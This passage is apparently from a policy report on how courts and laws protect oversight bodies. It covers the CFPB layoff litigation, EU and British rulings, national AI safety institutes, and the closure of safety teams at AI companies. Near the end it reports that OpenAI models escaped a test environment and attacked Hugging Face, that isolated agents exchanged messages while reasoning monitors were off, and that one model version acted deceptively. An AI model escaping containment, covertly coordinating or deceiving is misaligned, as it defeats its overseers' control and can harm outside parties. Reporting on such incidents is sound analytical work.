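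Jackson has not had to decide. In July both sides agreed that Brian Johnson, the President's nominee to run the bureau, should first review the plan if the Senate confirmed him (NTEU and CFPB's *Joint Status Report and Motion for Partial Stay of Proceedings* (2026)). Jackson paused the dispute on July 10, and the injunction remains in force for now. A Senate committee approved Johnson 13 to 11 on September 17, according to Mondaq's *Senate Banking Committee Advances Brian Johnson’s Nomination To Lead CFPB* (2026). On December 1 GAO reported that the layoff plan was still in litigation. If the Senate has not confirmed a director by January 3, 2027, the two sides must tell Jackson the next day whether the pause should end.

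### Obstacles to a lawsuit

The panel's opinion is no longer binding, but it is the most detailed account of the objections that a lawsuit over a hollowed-out agency will face. The full court or the Supreme Court could still adopt its reasoning.

#### Employees must go to the personnel board

The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 sends federal employees who lose their jobs to the Merit Systems Protection Board and sends many union disputes to a separate labor authority. The panel held that unions must also use these channels, even if they argue that the layoffs are part of an unconstitutional shutdown. The laid-off employees, who have the most obvious injury, therefore cannot go straight to an ordinary court.

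The board can reinstate an employee, but it decides after the dismissal and usually case by case. A favorable decision two years later might compensate a model evaluator without rebuilding the team. The board is also easy to disable. After President Trump dismissed one of its members, it lacked a quorum for about half of 2025 and could not decide appeals.

#### Others must show an injury

People outside the agency can sue in an ordinary court if they have standing. The administration argued that none of the outside plaintiffs did, but all three judges rejected this argument. The NAACP had been working with the bureau to help members who had survived the Los Angeles wildfires, and said the shutdown had kept the bureau from sending educational materials it had promised. One member, Juanita West-Tillman, had therefore lost something of at least some value, which was enough for standing.

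It is harder to find a counterpart to Juanita West-Tillman for an AI testing office. CAISI does not answer complaints or send materials to individuals. If it stopped testing, everyone would face a slightly higher risk from untested models, and courts do not treat a risk shared by the whole public as a personal injury. An AI developer that wanted a test would have a better claim, but few developers are likely to sue the government to have their models tested.

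Congress could make it easier for outsiders to sue by requiring CAISI to publish its evaluations. In 1998 the Supreme Court let a group of voters sue because they had not received information that, as they read a statute, the government had to make public. A researcher or company that relied on CAISI's reports might then be able to sue on the same basis. The current text of H.R. 9363 gives outsiders very little to sue over because it leaves publication to the director.

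#### The plaintiffs need a final and specific decision to challenge

The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts review an agency action if it is final and specific. The plaintiffs challenged Vought's email and an alleged decision to close the bureau, which they inferred from the email, the dismissals, the canceled contracts and the refusal of funding. The panel found that the email was temporary and settled nothing, and that the alleged decision was not reviewable because no one had announced it or made it binding on the staff.

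In Katsas's examples, plaintiffs could challenge a memo stating that the bureau is closed and that employees may no longer work, but not one stating that the director intends to close the bureau and that employees should prepare for it. In the second case, they would have to wait and challenge each layoff or canceled contract separately, in whichever forum handles that kind of dispute.

Pillard objected that this rewards officials who conceal what they are doing. The majority replied that the government cannot secretly end a program that gives people benefits, because those people will notice and can sue for what they are owed. That answer is reasonable for student loan help but poor for an oversight body, which mostly benefits people who will never deal with it. If CAISI quietly stopped testing for biological risks, no one would find out by being denied a benefit.

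Under the majority's reasoning, a court can still order an agency to take a specific action that a statute requires and that the agency has failed to take. "The director shall evaluate AI systems" is probably too general for such an order, but "The director shall publish an evaluation of each covered system within 90 days of its release" would be specific enough.

The plaintiffs also tried to avoid these limits by arguing that closing an agency without Congress violates the Constitution. The panel held that this was a claim that officials had broken a statute, so the usual limits still applied. It relied on *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), in which the Supreme Court refused to treat every presidential breach of a statute as a constitutional violation. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a liberal legal group that filed briefs for members of Congress, argues that *Dalton* left room for cases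 where the President has no power to act. The full court could accept that argument without turning every dispute over a statute into a constitutional case, because very few such disputes involve closing an agency.

#### Courts are reluctant to manage an agency

A court that finds a violation must then decide what to order. Banning all layoffs would block some lawful ones, while requiring the bureau to keep enough staff for its statutory duties would leave the judge to decide how many people that takes. The appeals court tried the second approach in April 2025, and within three weeks the two sides were back before it arguing over the numbers. The panel concluded that courts have neither the authority nor the competence to decide how many staff the bureau needs.

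In June 2025 the Supreme Court added another limit, holding in *Trump v. CASA* that federal courts probably may not issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. The administration argues that Jackson's order fails this test because it protects the whole bureau for the sake of a few plaintiffs. But the bureau can hardly help the NAACP's members without a working staff. *CASA* did not decide whether courts may still use the Administrative Procedure Act to cancel an agency's decision for everyone, so plaintiffs have one more reason to look for a written decision.

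### The Supreme Court's orders of July 2025

In February 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to prepare large-scale reductions in force. Unions, local governments and nonprofit groups sued, and in May Judge Illston blocked the layoffs at about 20 agencies because the President had not obtained Congress's approval for such a reorganization. On July 8 the Supreme Court lifted her order in *Trump v. American Federation of Government Employees*. It thought the President's instruction to plan layoffs was probably lawful, but gave no opinion on any agency's plan. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result because the plans were not before the Court. Justice Jackson dissented.

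The Education Department case did involve a specific layoff of nearly 1,400 people, which the department announced in March 2025. Together with voluntary departures, this would cut its workforce of about 4,100 roughly in half. The President also ordered the Secretary of Education to start closing the department as far as the law allowed. A judge in Boston found that the department could not perform its statutory duties with so few people and ordered it to reinstate the employees. On July 14 the Supreme Court suspended that order in *McMahon v. New York* without giving reasons. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, wrote in dissent that only Congress could abolish the department and that the layoffs were a way of abolishing it without Congress.

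Both orders were temporary and left the legality of the layoffs open, but the Education Department's layoffs went ahead that summer. The orders are hard to reconcile with the CFPB injunction. Both agencies were created by statute and have mandatory duties, and in both cases a judge found that the administration was making those duties impossible to perform. One practical difference is that Jackson froze the CFPB's layoffs before they took effect, while the Boston judge tried to reverse layoffs that the department had announced two months earlier. The Supreme Court also has not ruled on the CFPB injunction. An AI office that sued today could not count on the same result as in the CFPB case.

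Illston first blocked a government-wide instruction to plan staff cuts, but the Supreme Court lifted her order. A year later, in the same lawsuit, she ruled against one department's plan to cut staff at FEMA, under a statute that specifically protected that agency. She told the two sides to work out a remedy rather than ordering one herself. The department had not carried out the full 50% cut, but thousands of people had already left FEMA.

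### Riders and settlements

Congress can prevent layoffs without a lawsuit by attaching a condition, known as a rider, to a spending law. During the 43-day government shutdown in the fall of 2025, the administration sent layoff notices to about 4,200 employees at seven agencies, including Commerce. A rider in the law that reopened the government in November canceled those layoffs and barred agencies from spending money on new ones until January 30, 2026. In December Judge Illston relied on the rider to stop layoffs at the State Department and several other agencies.

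A rider like this avoids most of the problems in *NTEU v. Vought*. A judge does not have to work out what the agency intends or how many employees it needs, because any layoff breaks the rule. But this one lasted less than three months, and Congress passed it only because the administration needed votes to end the government shutdown. It also did not stop people from leaving voluntarily.

Unions had separately sued over the shutdown layoffs, and a California judge blocked the layoffs. The administration settled the case in September 2026. According to Common Dreams, the settlement requires the White House budget office and OPM to withdraw their guidance authorizing layoffs during shutdowns, and agencies must remove the general permission for them from their shutdown plans. An agency that later wants to allow such layoffs must give the unions 30 days' notice and publish its new plan.

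The settlement therefore does not ban layoffs, even during a shutdown. Its main value is the notice, which gives the unions time to go to court before anyone loses a job. A settlement can also survive a change of majority in Congress. But it normally binds only the agencies and unions that agreed to it, so an office whose staff have no union may have nobody to enforce it.

### What the CFPB's plaintiffs have preserved

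The plaintiffs in *NTEU v. Vought* have done about as well as anyone in their position could expect, but the bureau still shrank from 1,748 employees in January 2025 to 1,069 in July 2026, according to GAO figures quoted in Popular Information's *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers*. The 679 employees who left retired or otherwise departed voluntarily, so the injunction did not cover them. Their departures took the bureau more than halfway to the 556 employees in the plan that the court has not allowed.

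Officials can reduce staff without layoffs by encouraging people to leave. In May 2026 the bureau said it would reassign all staff to Washington, after closing its regional offices. Cai (2026), in *Federal court blocks Trump from enacting new plans to slash consumer watchdog*, noted that the move was likely to drive resignations, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB and NTEU jointly seek and obtain stay of litigation* (2026) compared it to a backhand reduction in force. The bureau has put the move on hold until it has a confirmed director. Earlier in 2026 the administration argued that the bureau would soon be unable to afford the staff the injunction protected, but in July the bureau's chief financial officer told the court that it could afford its remaining employees indefinitely, partly because so many others had left.

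The remaining staff also do much less of the work that made the bureau an oversight body. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* found that the bureau had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations of financial companies and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. It has started one new enforcement case under its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year in the past. Popular Information reports that the case ended in a $1 fine. An injunction can keep an investigator employed, but courts almost never order an agency to investigate a particular company.

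Some of this is the ordinary result of an election. A new administration may decide that an agency has been too aggressive, and the bureau says it is reducing the burden on business and respecting the limits of its powers. Judges would be taking on a political role if they made it enforce the law as vigorously as its previous leaders did. That concern is weaker when officials stop an agency from performing duties that Congress requires, as Jackson found they were trying to do in 2025.

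The bureau still has about five times as many employees as the April 2025 plan would have left, along with its complaint service, its records and all its legal powers. A future director who wanted to enforce the law could start with more than a thousand people, many of whom know how to examine a bank. USAID, whose defenders lost in court, has nothing comparable to rebuild from.

An AI testing office would probably lose more of its value during a lawsuit of the same length. It would start with far fewer people, so a handful of resignations could end its work on biological risks. Its evaluators could find better-paid jobs at AI companies within weeks. By the time a court ruled, developers might already have replaced the models that the office was defending its right to test.

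## Protection of oversight bodies in the European Union, Britain and South Korea

Courts in the European Union, Britain and South Korea do not apply the doctrine behind *Trump v. Slaughter*, so legislators there have more freedom than Congress to protect the head of an oversight body. EU law goes further and forbids national governments to dismiss some regulators early, even if the national constitution calls for the dismissal. But legislators have given very little of this protection to the offices that test advanced AI models.

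### Two rulings on closure by reorganization

#### Hungary's data protection supervisor

András Jóri became Hungary's data protection supervisor in September 2008 for a six-year term. EU law required every member state to have such an authority and to let it act with "complete independence." Hungarian law allowed parliament to force the supervisor out early only on narrow grounds, such as failing to do the job for more than 90 days, and only by a two-thirds vote.

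Jóri carried out prominent investigations into the government's handling of personal data, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal*. In July 2011 parliament passed a government bill that replaced the supervisor with a new authority. A transitional provision of Hungary's new constitution then ended Jóri's term on December 31, 2011, nearly three years early. The President appointed Attila Péterfalvi, the Prime Minister's nominee, to run the new authority for nine years.

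The European Commission, the EU's executive, can sue member states that break EU law, and it sued Hungary in June 2012. Hungary replied that independence protects an authority's work, not the person who leads it, so a change of leader did not matter as long as nobody gave the authority instructions. It also argued that member states may choose what form the authority takes, and that Jóri had not wanted to lead the new authority.

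In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the defense that freedom from instructions is enough to make a supervisor independent, though it accepted that this freedom is essential. A supervisor who could lose the job at any moment might begin to anticipate the government's wishes, which the Court called "prior compliance." Even a supervisor who resisted that pressure would not be above suspicion. A state must therefore let the supervisor serve the full term unless a ground for removal already in the law applies.

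The Court applied the same rule to reorganizations. Hungary was free to change its institutional model, but the change could not justify removing Jóri without transitional measures that let him finish his term. The old and new offices had essentially the same tasks, and the new one took over the old one's files. Hungary could not rely on its constitution either, because no domestic law can excuse a member state's breach of EU law.

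Jóri gained little from the ruling against Hungary, which came with less than six months of his term left. In a case of this type the Court only declares that a state has broken the law, and the state must work out how to comply. If it doesn't, the Commission can bring a second case and ask for financial penalties. Hungary had argued that compliance was impossible, since reinstating Jóri would cut short Péterfalvi's term and so repeat the offense. The Court answered that this had no bearing on whether Hungary had broken the law, and refused to declare that its ruling left Péterfalvi's term unaffected. Privacy Laws & Business inferred that Jóri should get the job back, but Péterfalvi kept it.

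Hungary's argument about compliance was self-serving, but the problem is real. If a government fills the new post quickly, the new appointee also has a claim to independence, and a court that rules two years later cannot uphold both claims.

#### Spain's telecoms regulator

A 2013 Spanish law merged eight regulators, including those for competition, energy, post and telecoms, into a single National Commission for Markets and Competition (CNMC). The government said it wanted economies of scale and a consistent approach across industries.

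Bernardo Lorenzo, the president of Spain's telecoms regulator, and Xabier Ormaetxea, a member of its board, began six-year terms in May 2011. Spanish law listed the grounds for ending a term early, including resignation, permanent incapacity, conviction for an intentional crime and serious breach of duty. In October 2013 the government dismissed both men by decree, although none of these grounds applied, and backdated the dismissals by four days. Board members at other merged regulators also lost their posts early, but only these two went to court, according to *Towards a higher degree of independence of competition authorities* (Pico and Rodríguez-Toquero Aymerich, 2017).

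EU telecoms law allowed heads and board members of regulators to be dismissed "only if they no longer fulfil the conditions required" for their duties, and national law had to set those conditions in advance (quoted in EU Law Radar's *Case C-424/15, Ormaetxea Garai*). Spain's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether a merger could be an exception.

The Court ruled that Spain could merge its regulators, even in the middle of their members' terms, provided that the new body was competent, independent, impartial and transparent and that companies could appeal against its decisions (Tribunal de Justicia de la Unión Europea, *Sentencia de 19 de octubre de 2016*, 2016). But Spain could not dismiss the members early merely because of the merger unless it had rules to ensure that this did not compromise their independence. The Court reasoned that if a reform could immediately end even one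 board member's term, people would have reason to doubt the regulator's neutrality.

Spain could have met this requirement fairly easily. When it reformed the same regulators in 2011, it let the sitting presidents finish their terms and replaced board members gradually. Yves Bot, the advocate general who advised the Court on the case, thought a similar arrangement in 2013 would have satisfied EU law, as Pico and Rodríguez-Toquero Aymerich point out.

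Lorenzo and Ormaetxea did much better than Jóri because they had sued in a national court that could cancel the decrees. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia de 19 de enero de 2017* (2017) annulled both dismissals and ordered the government to restore the two men to the regulator, with back pay and interest. It allowed for compensation instead if reinstatement proved impossible. Both joined the board of the merged regulator in September 2017 (CNMC, 2017), although Lorenzo returned as an ordinary member rather than as a president. This was almost four years after the dismissals, and their original terms would have ended that May.

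#### How far the rule reaches

Under these two rulings, a government may abolish, merge or rename an independent authority, but if the authority's tasks continue, its leaders must normally be able to finish their terms. A government therefore can't easily use a reorganization to remove a particular regulator. American law has no such general rule. Congress would have to write the protection into each statute, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* the courts would often strike it down.

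A single country also cannot easily escape the rule. Hungary's parliament could rewrite Hungarian law, and even the constitution, but it could not repeal the EU directive that required an independent authority to exist. A member state that wanted to end data protection oversight altogether would need the EU's institutions and most member governments to agree.

But the rule protects only the leaders. The telecoms directive also required governments to give regulators enough staff and a separate annual budget, and neither case tested how a court would enforce that. The rule also applies only where EU legislation demands independence, and it limits the grounds for dismissal without forbidding governments to hold the power to dismiss. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-378/19 President of the Slovak Republic* (2020) found that Slovakia had not broken electricity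 law merely by moving the power to appoint and dismiss its regulator's head from the President to the government.

EU legislators have since tightened the rules. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, requires terms of at least four years for members of data protection authorities and allows dismissal only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. *Directive (EU) 2018/1972 of the European Parliament and of the Council* gives the heads of telecoms regulators terms of at least three years. It also requires national law to set the grounds for dismissal before the head is appointed, so a government cannot add new ones during the term.

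### National authorities under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires each member state to name at least two kinds of authority. Market surveillance authorities check AI systems that are on sale or in use, and notifying authorities approve the organizations that certify certain systems before sale. Article 70 of the act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 70* page, requires both to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias." Governments must give these authorities adequate money, equipment and staff with expertise in AI and related fields. Governments must review the authorities' needs every year and report to the Commission every two years on whether the resources are adequate.

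These duties on resources are more specific than anything American law requires for CAISI. But "adequate" is a vague standard, and if a government underfunded its authority, the Commission would probably question it for a long time before any case reached a court.

Article 70 does not require complete independence, and it sets no minimum term or rules on dismissal. If a government dismissed the head of its AI authority in a reorganization, the official could cite *Commission v Hungary*, where the Court derived a right to finish the term from a general requirement of independence. The government could reply that the data protection directive had stronger wording, and that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority for personal data but not for AI. The government would have the better argument if national law had never given the official a fixed term, because the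 Court would have no term to protect.

The act requires more independence from authorities that oversee the most sensitive uses of AI. Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's telecoms and energy network regulator, explains that a market surveillance authority must be "fully independent" in the fields of biometrics, law enforcement, migration, asylum, border control and justice. In these areas, the act requires governments to use their data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions, including the limits on dismissal. This makes sense because the authority will often be checking the police or another part of its own government.

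A government can also protect its AI authority indirectly by giving the role to an established regulator. If a telecoms regulator took it on, the 2018 directive would still protect its head's term in a dispute with ministers over AI, and ministers would find it difficult to dismiss the head from the AI role alone. They could still move the AI work to another agency, because the AI Act lets each state choose its authorities.

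### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office in Brussels, not national authorities, supervises the developers of the most capable models. It also coordinated the EU's code of practice for those developers. The office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy, and the Commission set it up by its own decision in January 2024, several months before the AI Act became law.

The EU's AI Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, not as an agency with its own founding statute, and provides that every reference to the office means the Commission. The act gives the Commission the exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission must entrust that work to the AI Office, but "without prejudice to the powers of organisation of the Commission," so it may rearrange the office.

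EU law therefore protects the supervision of AI models better than it protects the AI Office itself. If the Commission stopped supervising AI models altogether, the European Parliament, the Council (which represents the member states' governments) or any member state could ask the Court of Justice to declare this failure to act unlawful. Unlike people suing over CAISI, they would not have to show that they had been injured themselves. But the Commission would be using its ordinary powers as an employer if it merged the AI Office into another unit, replaced its director or moved half its evaluators to other work. It can reassign permanent EU officials fairly easily, although it is hard to dismiss them.

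The office's responsibilities have grown without any change in its status. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, was published in July 2026. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the law extended the office's exclusive authority to more AI systems, such as those built into very large online platforms and search engines, and gave it new powers of investigation. Exceptions apply to areas such as law enforcement and the courts. The new powers have applied since August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

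The office has some independence from national governments and companies, because the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from either. But it is not independent of the commissioners, who also negotiate trade deals and want European AI companies to grow. If a foreign government threatened tariffs over an AI investigation, the investigators' superiors would be the ones weighing the threat.

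EU legislators have already created stronger protection for the European Data Protection Supervisor, who checks how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. The Parliament and the Council appoint the supervisor for five years. Only the Court of Justice can dismiss the supervisor early, and only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. The Court used these rules as evidence of what independence requires when it decided Jóri's case, *Commission v Hungary*.

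Copying this arrangement could lead to a legal dispute. Since the 1950s the Court has limited how much discretion EU institutions can hand to separate agencies, and deciding whether to fine an AI developer involves a lot of discretion. Keeping enforcement inside the Commission avoids that dispute. Letting a separate agency test AI models and publish the results would be much less open to challenge, so the EU could probably separate the evaluators from the officials who decide on penalties.

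### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after an international summit at Bletchley Park, and built it from a task force that had started work that April. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes it as the first government-backed AI safety body in the world. The institute tests advanced models, mostly with the developers' cooperation, and studies how to make them safer.

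Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal existence of its own. It describes itself as a research organization within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. British ministers can create or close a unit inside their department without an act of Parliament. The department has no founding statute either. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak created it in February 2023 by splitting up another department.

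In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on freedom of speech. The OECD describes the result as a broader mandate, so the change did not obviously narrow the institute's work. Parliament did not vote on the change. Kyle informed members in a written statement, the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), which connected the institute's work to national security.

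The institute had about £66 million a year in 2025, several times what CAISI receives. Parliament votes money to the department, which decides how much the institute gets. British spending law limits what a department may spend but does not normally oblige it to spend the full amount, so Britain has no equivalent of the disputes over impoundment. A minister could halve the institute's budget and then defend the decision in Parliament.

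#### The promise of a statute

The Labour Party won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. That November, Kyle said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, with more independence from ministers. The government postponed the bill in 2025. In late 2026 the institute was still part of the department.

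Kyle's promise of an "arm's-length body" was also weaker than it sounded, because in British usage the term includes executive agencies, which have their own chief executive and accounts but legally remain part of a department. Ministers could turn the institute into an executive agency without legislation and later reverse the change. The institute would have firmer protection only if the bill made it a separate legal body and listed its duties.

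Parliament could give oversight bodies much stronger protection. For example, the Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits government departments, serves a single ten-year term and can be removed only if both Houses of Parliament ask the monarch to do so. No British court would hold that such protection takes too much power from the Prime Minister.

#### The Public Bodies Act 2011

A founding statute protects a public body only to the extent that the statute is hard to undo. The British coalition government that took office in 2010 wanted to close or merge many public bodies, a large share of them statutory, without passing a separate act for each. The Public Bodies Act 2011 let ministers do this by order. Its schedules listed the bodies by whether ministers could abolish them, merge them, or change their constitution, funding or functions.

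A minister first had to consult the body and the people it affected. The minister also had to believe the change would improve how public functions were carried out and would not remove any necessary protection. Both Houses then had to approve the order, as under the last American reorganization law, but could not amend it.

In 2013 ministers used the act to abolish the Administrative Justice and Tribunals Council, a statutory body that reviewed how well tribunals for disputes between citizens and the state were working. If an order under the act transferred responsibility for scrutinising ministers, that scrutiny had to remain independent of them, but an order could also end it altogether.

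Parliament also limited the powers the act gave ministers. The House of Lords persuaded the government to take some bodies off the lists, including the Youth Justice Board, which oversees the youth justice system. Each listing expired after five years, so ministers can no longer use the act unless Parliament lists new bodies. The act is therefore less of a threat to a future AI institute than a similar new act, which a government with a majority could pass.

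The ordinary procedure for abolishing a public body, a full act of Parliament, can delay its closure by years. Ministers announced in August 2010 that they would abolish the Audit Commission, which audited English local authorities, but because they did so by a full act, it did not close until March 2015. Parliament therefore had several years to decide who would do the auditing afterwards.

### South Korea's AI Safety Institute

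Of the three jurisdictions, only South Korea has a statute that names its AI safety institute. The government opened the institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state-funded laboratory. A month later the National Assembly passed the statute, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026.

Under Article 12 of the act, the Minister of Science and ICT "may" operate an AI safety research institute to protect people's lives, health and property from the risks of AI. The institute's listed work includes analyzing risks, developing ways to evaluate AI systems, researching safety technology and standards, and cooperating with other countries. The government "may" also contribute to the institute's costs, within budget limits.

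The Korean law therefore permits the institute but does not require it, so a minister could close it without breaking Article 12. The article also sets no term for the institute's director and no minimum budget. H.R. 9363 would give CAISI a firmer legal basis, but unlike the Korean article, the American bill has an end date.

A permissive clause still has some value, because it settles that the ministry may run and fund the institute, which makes the institute easier to defend when the ministry draws up its budget. The rest of the act also gives the ministry a practical reason to keep it. Developers of AI systems trained with very large amounts of computing power must assess and reduce the risks of those systems and report the results to the minister. Supporting this work is one of the institute's listed tasks. If the institute closed, the minister would still receive the reports and would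 need other people who could understand them.

### The AI bodies compared

| Body | Legal basis | Who can close it | Leader's tenure | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Commerce Department decision | Secretary of Commerce | None | About $15 million in 2026, with no statutory minimum |
| AI Office (EU) | Commission decision; the AI Act gives its tasks to the Commission | The Commission, which must still do the work | No protected term | Share of the Commission's budget |
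| National AI authorities (EU) | AI Act and national law | National government or parliament, which must name a replacement | Protected in sensitive fields such as policing; otherwise depends on national law | Must be "adequate" |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | Ministerial decision | The responsible minister | None | About £66 million in 2025, set by the department |
| AI Safety Institute (South Korea) | AI Basic Act, which permits it | The responsible minister | None in the act | Optional, within the state budget |

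Each of the four bodies that specialize in testing or supervising advanced models depends on a decision that a minister, a department head or the Commission can reverse. The national authorities have firmer protection, but most of their work concerns AI products rather than the most capable models.

Legal protection also does not correlate with resources. The British institute has one of the weakest legal positions in the table, but it has far more money than its American counterpart because successive British governments have wanted the institute. This arrangement has worked well so far and lets ministers expand the institute quickly without legislation, but it would not protect the institute from a minister who wanted to close it.

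## Closures of safety teams at AI companies and what current law requires

British ministers can close the AI Security Institute without a vote, but they have to defend the decision in Parliament. An AI company that closes a safety team usually does not have to announce or explain the decision. The public learned of most of the closures described here from journalists.

### Teams that companies have closed or broken up

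| Team | Ended | What happened to the staff | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, ethics and society | March 2023 | Microsoft laid off the last seven people | Staff elsewhere shared responsibility for AI ethics |
| Meta, Responsible AI | November 2023 | Most moved to the generative AI group | The work would be closer to products |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | May 2024 | The leaders resigned; others joined research groups | Closer integration with research |
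| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Its head resigned; other departments absorbed the team | Redistribution of the work |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Early 2026 | All seven moved to other teams | Routine reorganization |
| OpenAI, Preparedness | July 2026 (disputed) | Senior staff in existing teams took over its subjects | "Streamlining"; OpenAI denies disbanding it |

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. The team lasted only until May 2024, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." According to the AI industry newsletter Obsolete, Fortune reported that the team never got the promised computing power. OpenAI had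 made the promise in a public announcement, so the team had no contract to enforce.

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its head, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, partly because OpenAI limited what its staff could publish. He wrote that no leading AI company was ready for AGI. The head of the Mission Alignment team, Joshua Achiam, stayed on in early 2026 as "chief futurist" but had left by August.

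The teams at Microsoft and Meta dealt more with fairness and misuse than with catastrophic risk. Microsoft cut its team from about 30 people in 2020 to seven after a reorganization in late 2022, then closed it during a round of 10,000 layoffs. It kept a central Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, but lost a group that helped product designers apply them. OpenAI, by contrast, has mostly broken up central groups.

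#### Two accounts of the Preparedness team

OpenAI set up the Preparedness team in late 2023. Its first head, Aleksander Madry, told the Senate in a written statement that the team would carry out research, evaluations, monitoring and forecasting, and report its findings regularly. OpenAI moved Madry to other work in July 2024. The next head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in early 2025 to become an intern on a health care team, and the change became public only weeks later. A spokesperson then told Obsolete that several teams already shared the preparedness work. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead the team.

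According to an August 2026 Financial Times report, OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, days after disclosing that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The closure was reportedly part of a "streamlining" process (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

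OpenAI denied disbanding its AI risk team. It told TNW and ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026) that it has research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, who all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

The two accounts may describe the same arrangement, since three leaders with a common boss could be a team or what remains of one after its staff have moved elsewhere. OpenAI gave no headcount or budget in its denial and named no head of Preparedness, so it is unclear how much of the team is left. If the Financial Times is right, this was at least the second time OpenAI had spread the work across the company, after the changes of early 2025.

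### Embedded or separate

Companies usually defend these changes by arguing that safety staff achieve more inside the teams that build the models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the 2026 restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development," according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. An evaluator who works beside the engineers can hear about a risky design while it is still easy to change, whereas a separate team may not see the model until the company already wants to release it.

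Critics reply that embedding leaves no separate team to raise concerns. An evaluator whose manager is responsible for a launch date has a reason to keep quiet, and a specialist in biology may miss a danger that depends on the model's hacking skills. TNW pointed out that regulators, reporters and the company's own staff can hold a named team responsible for its decisions on catastrophic risk. That is harder when people in different teams each make part of the decision.

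In July 2026, shortly before the reported end of the Preparedness team, OpenAI put all its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, noted that this was the second such merger in less than two years. One executive responsible for both research and safety can now settle a disagreement between the two staffs without it reaching the chief executive or the board.

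The evidence on which arrangement works better is thin, but some of it favors OpenAI's. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's highest risk level for hacking. OpenAI paused some of the model's training and testing. In September it decided not to release the next version, which had behaved more deceptively and had not reliably kept to its assigned tasks, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. Jain, the head of safety systems, explained that decision to journalists. OpenAI made both decisions after the reported breakup, so the new structure can evidently still stop a release.

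On either account, OpenAI also still had a Preparedness team while the problems behind the Hugging Face attack were building up. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's move away from nonprofit control, staff noticed in May that supposedly isolated AI agents were exchanging messages. On June 27, the coalition says, responders connected suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required." It adds that the company's tools for monitoring the models' reasoning were not running on the tests involved. The Preparedness team did not prevent any of this, although it is not publicly known whether the team objected.

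Other evidence supports the critics. The Superalignment team's missing computing power suggests that a separate team can also be weak if it depends on the rest of the company for resources. A former employee told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. The two decisions about Astra came after a public scandal, when caution was easier to defend. OpenAI's decisions will be a more useful test when a delay would cost it a lot of money and nobody outside is watching.

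It would help to know how often safety staff objected to a release or a test, and how often they were overruled, before and after each reorganization. OpenAI's policy is to document its safety committee's advice, so much of this information should exist. Without it, the case for embedding analysts is reasonable, but the case for putting them under the head of research is much weaker, because analysts could sit with the engineers and still report to someone else.

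### Why default law allows it

At-will employment lets a company dismiss or reassign people, and OpenAI mostly chose reassignment. Federal law requires 60 days' notice of some mass layoffs, but generally only if at least 50 people at one site lose their jobs. The last seven members of Microsoft's ethics team would not have reached that number by themselves.

Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, usually defer to directors. The main exception is that a board must make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's most important risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee or regular process for overseeing food safety. Directors of an AI company who received no reports on dangerous models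 might face a similar lawsuit. But a board that moved safety work to another department and kept receiving reports on it would have a good defense.

People outside the company have even less legal basis for challenging a closure. A user or researcher has no contract with the company about its safety team, and would face the same standing problem as someone suing over CAISI. A state attorney general can sue without having suffered a personal injury, but must point to a law the company has broken. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also have an agreement with OpenAI, made as part of its 2025 restructuring, that gives a committee of the nonprofit's board power over safety decisions.

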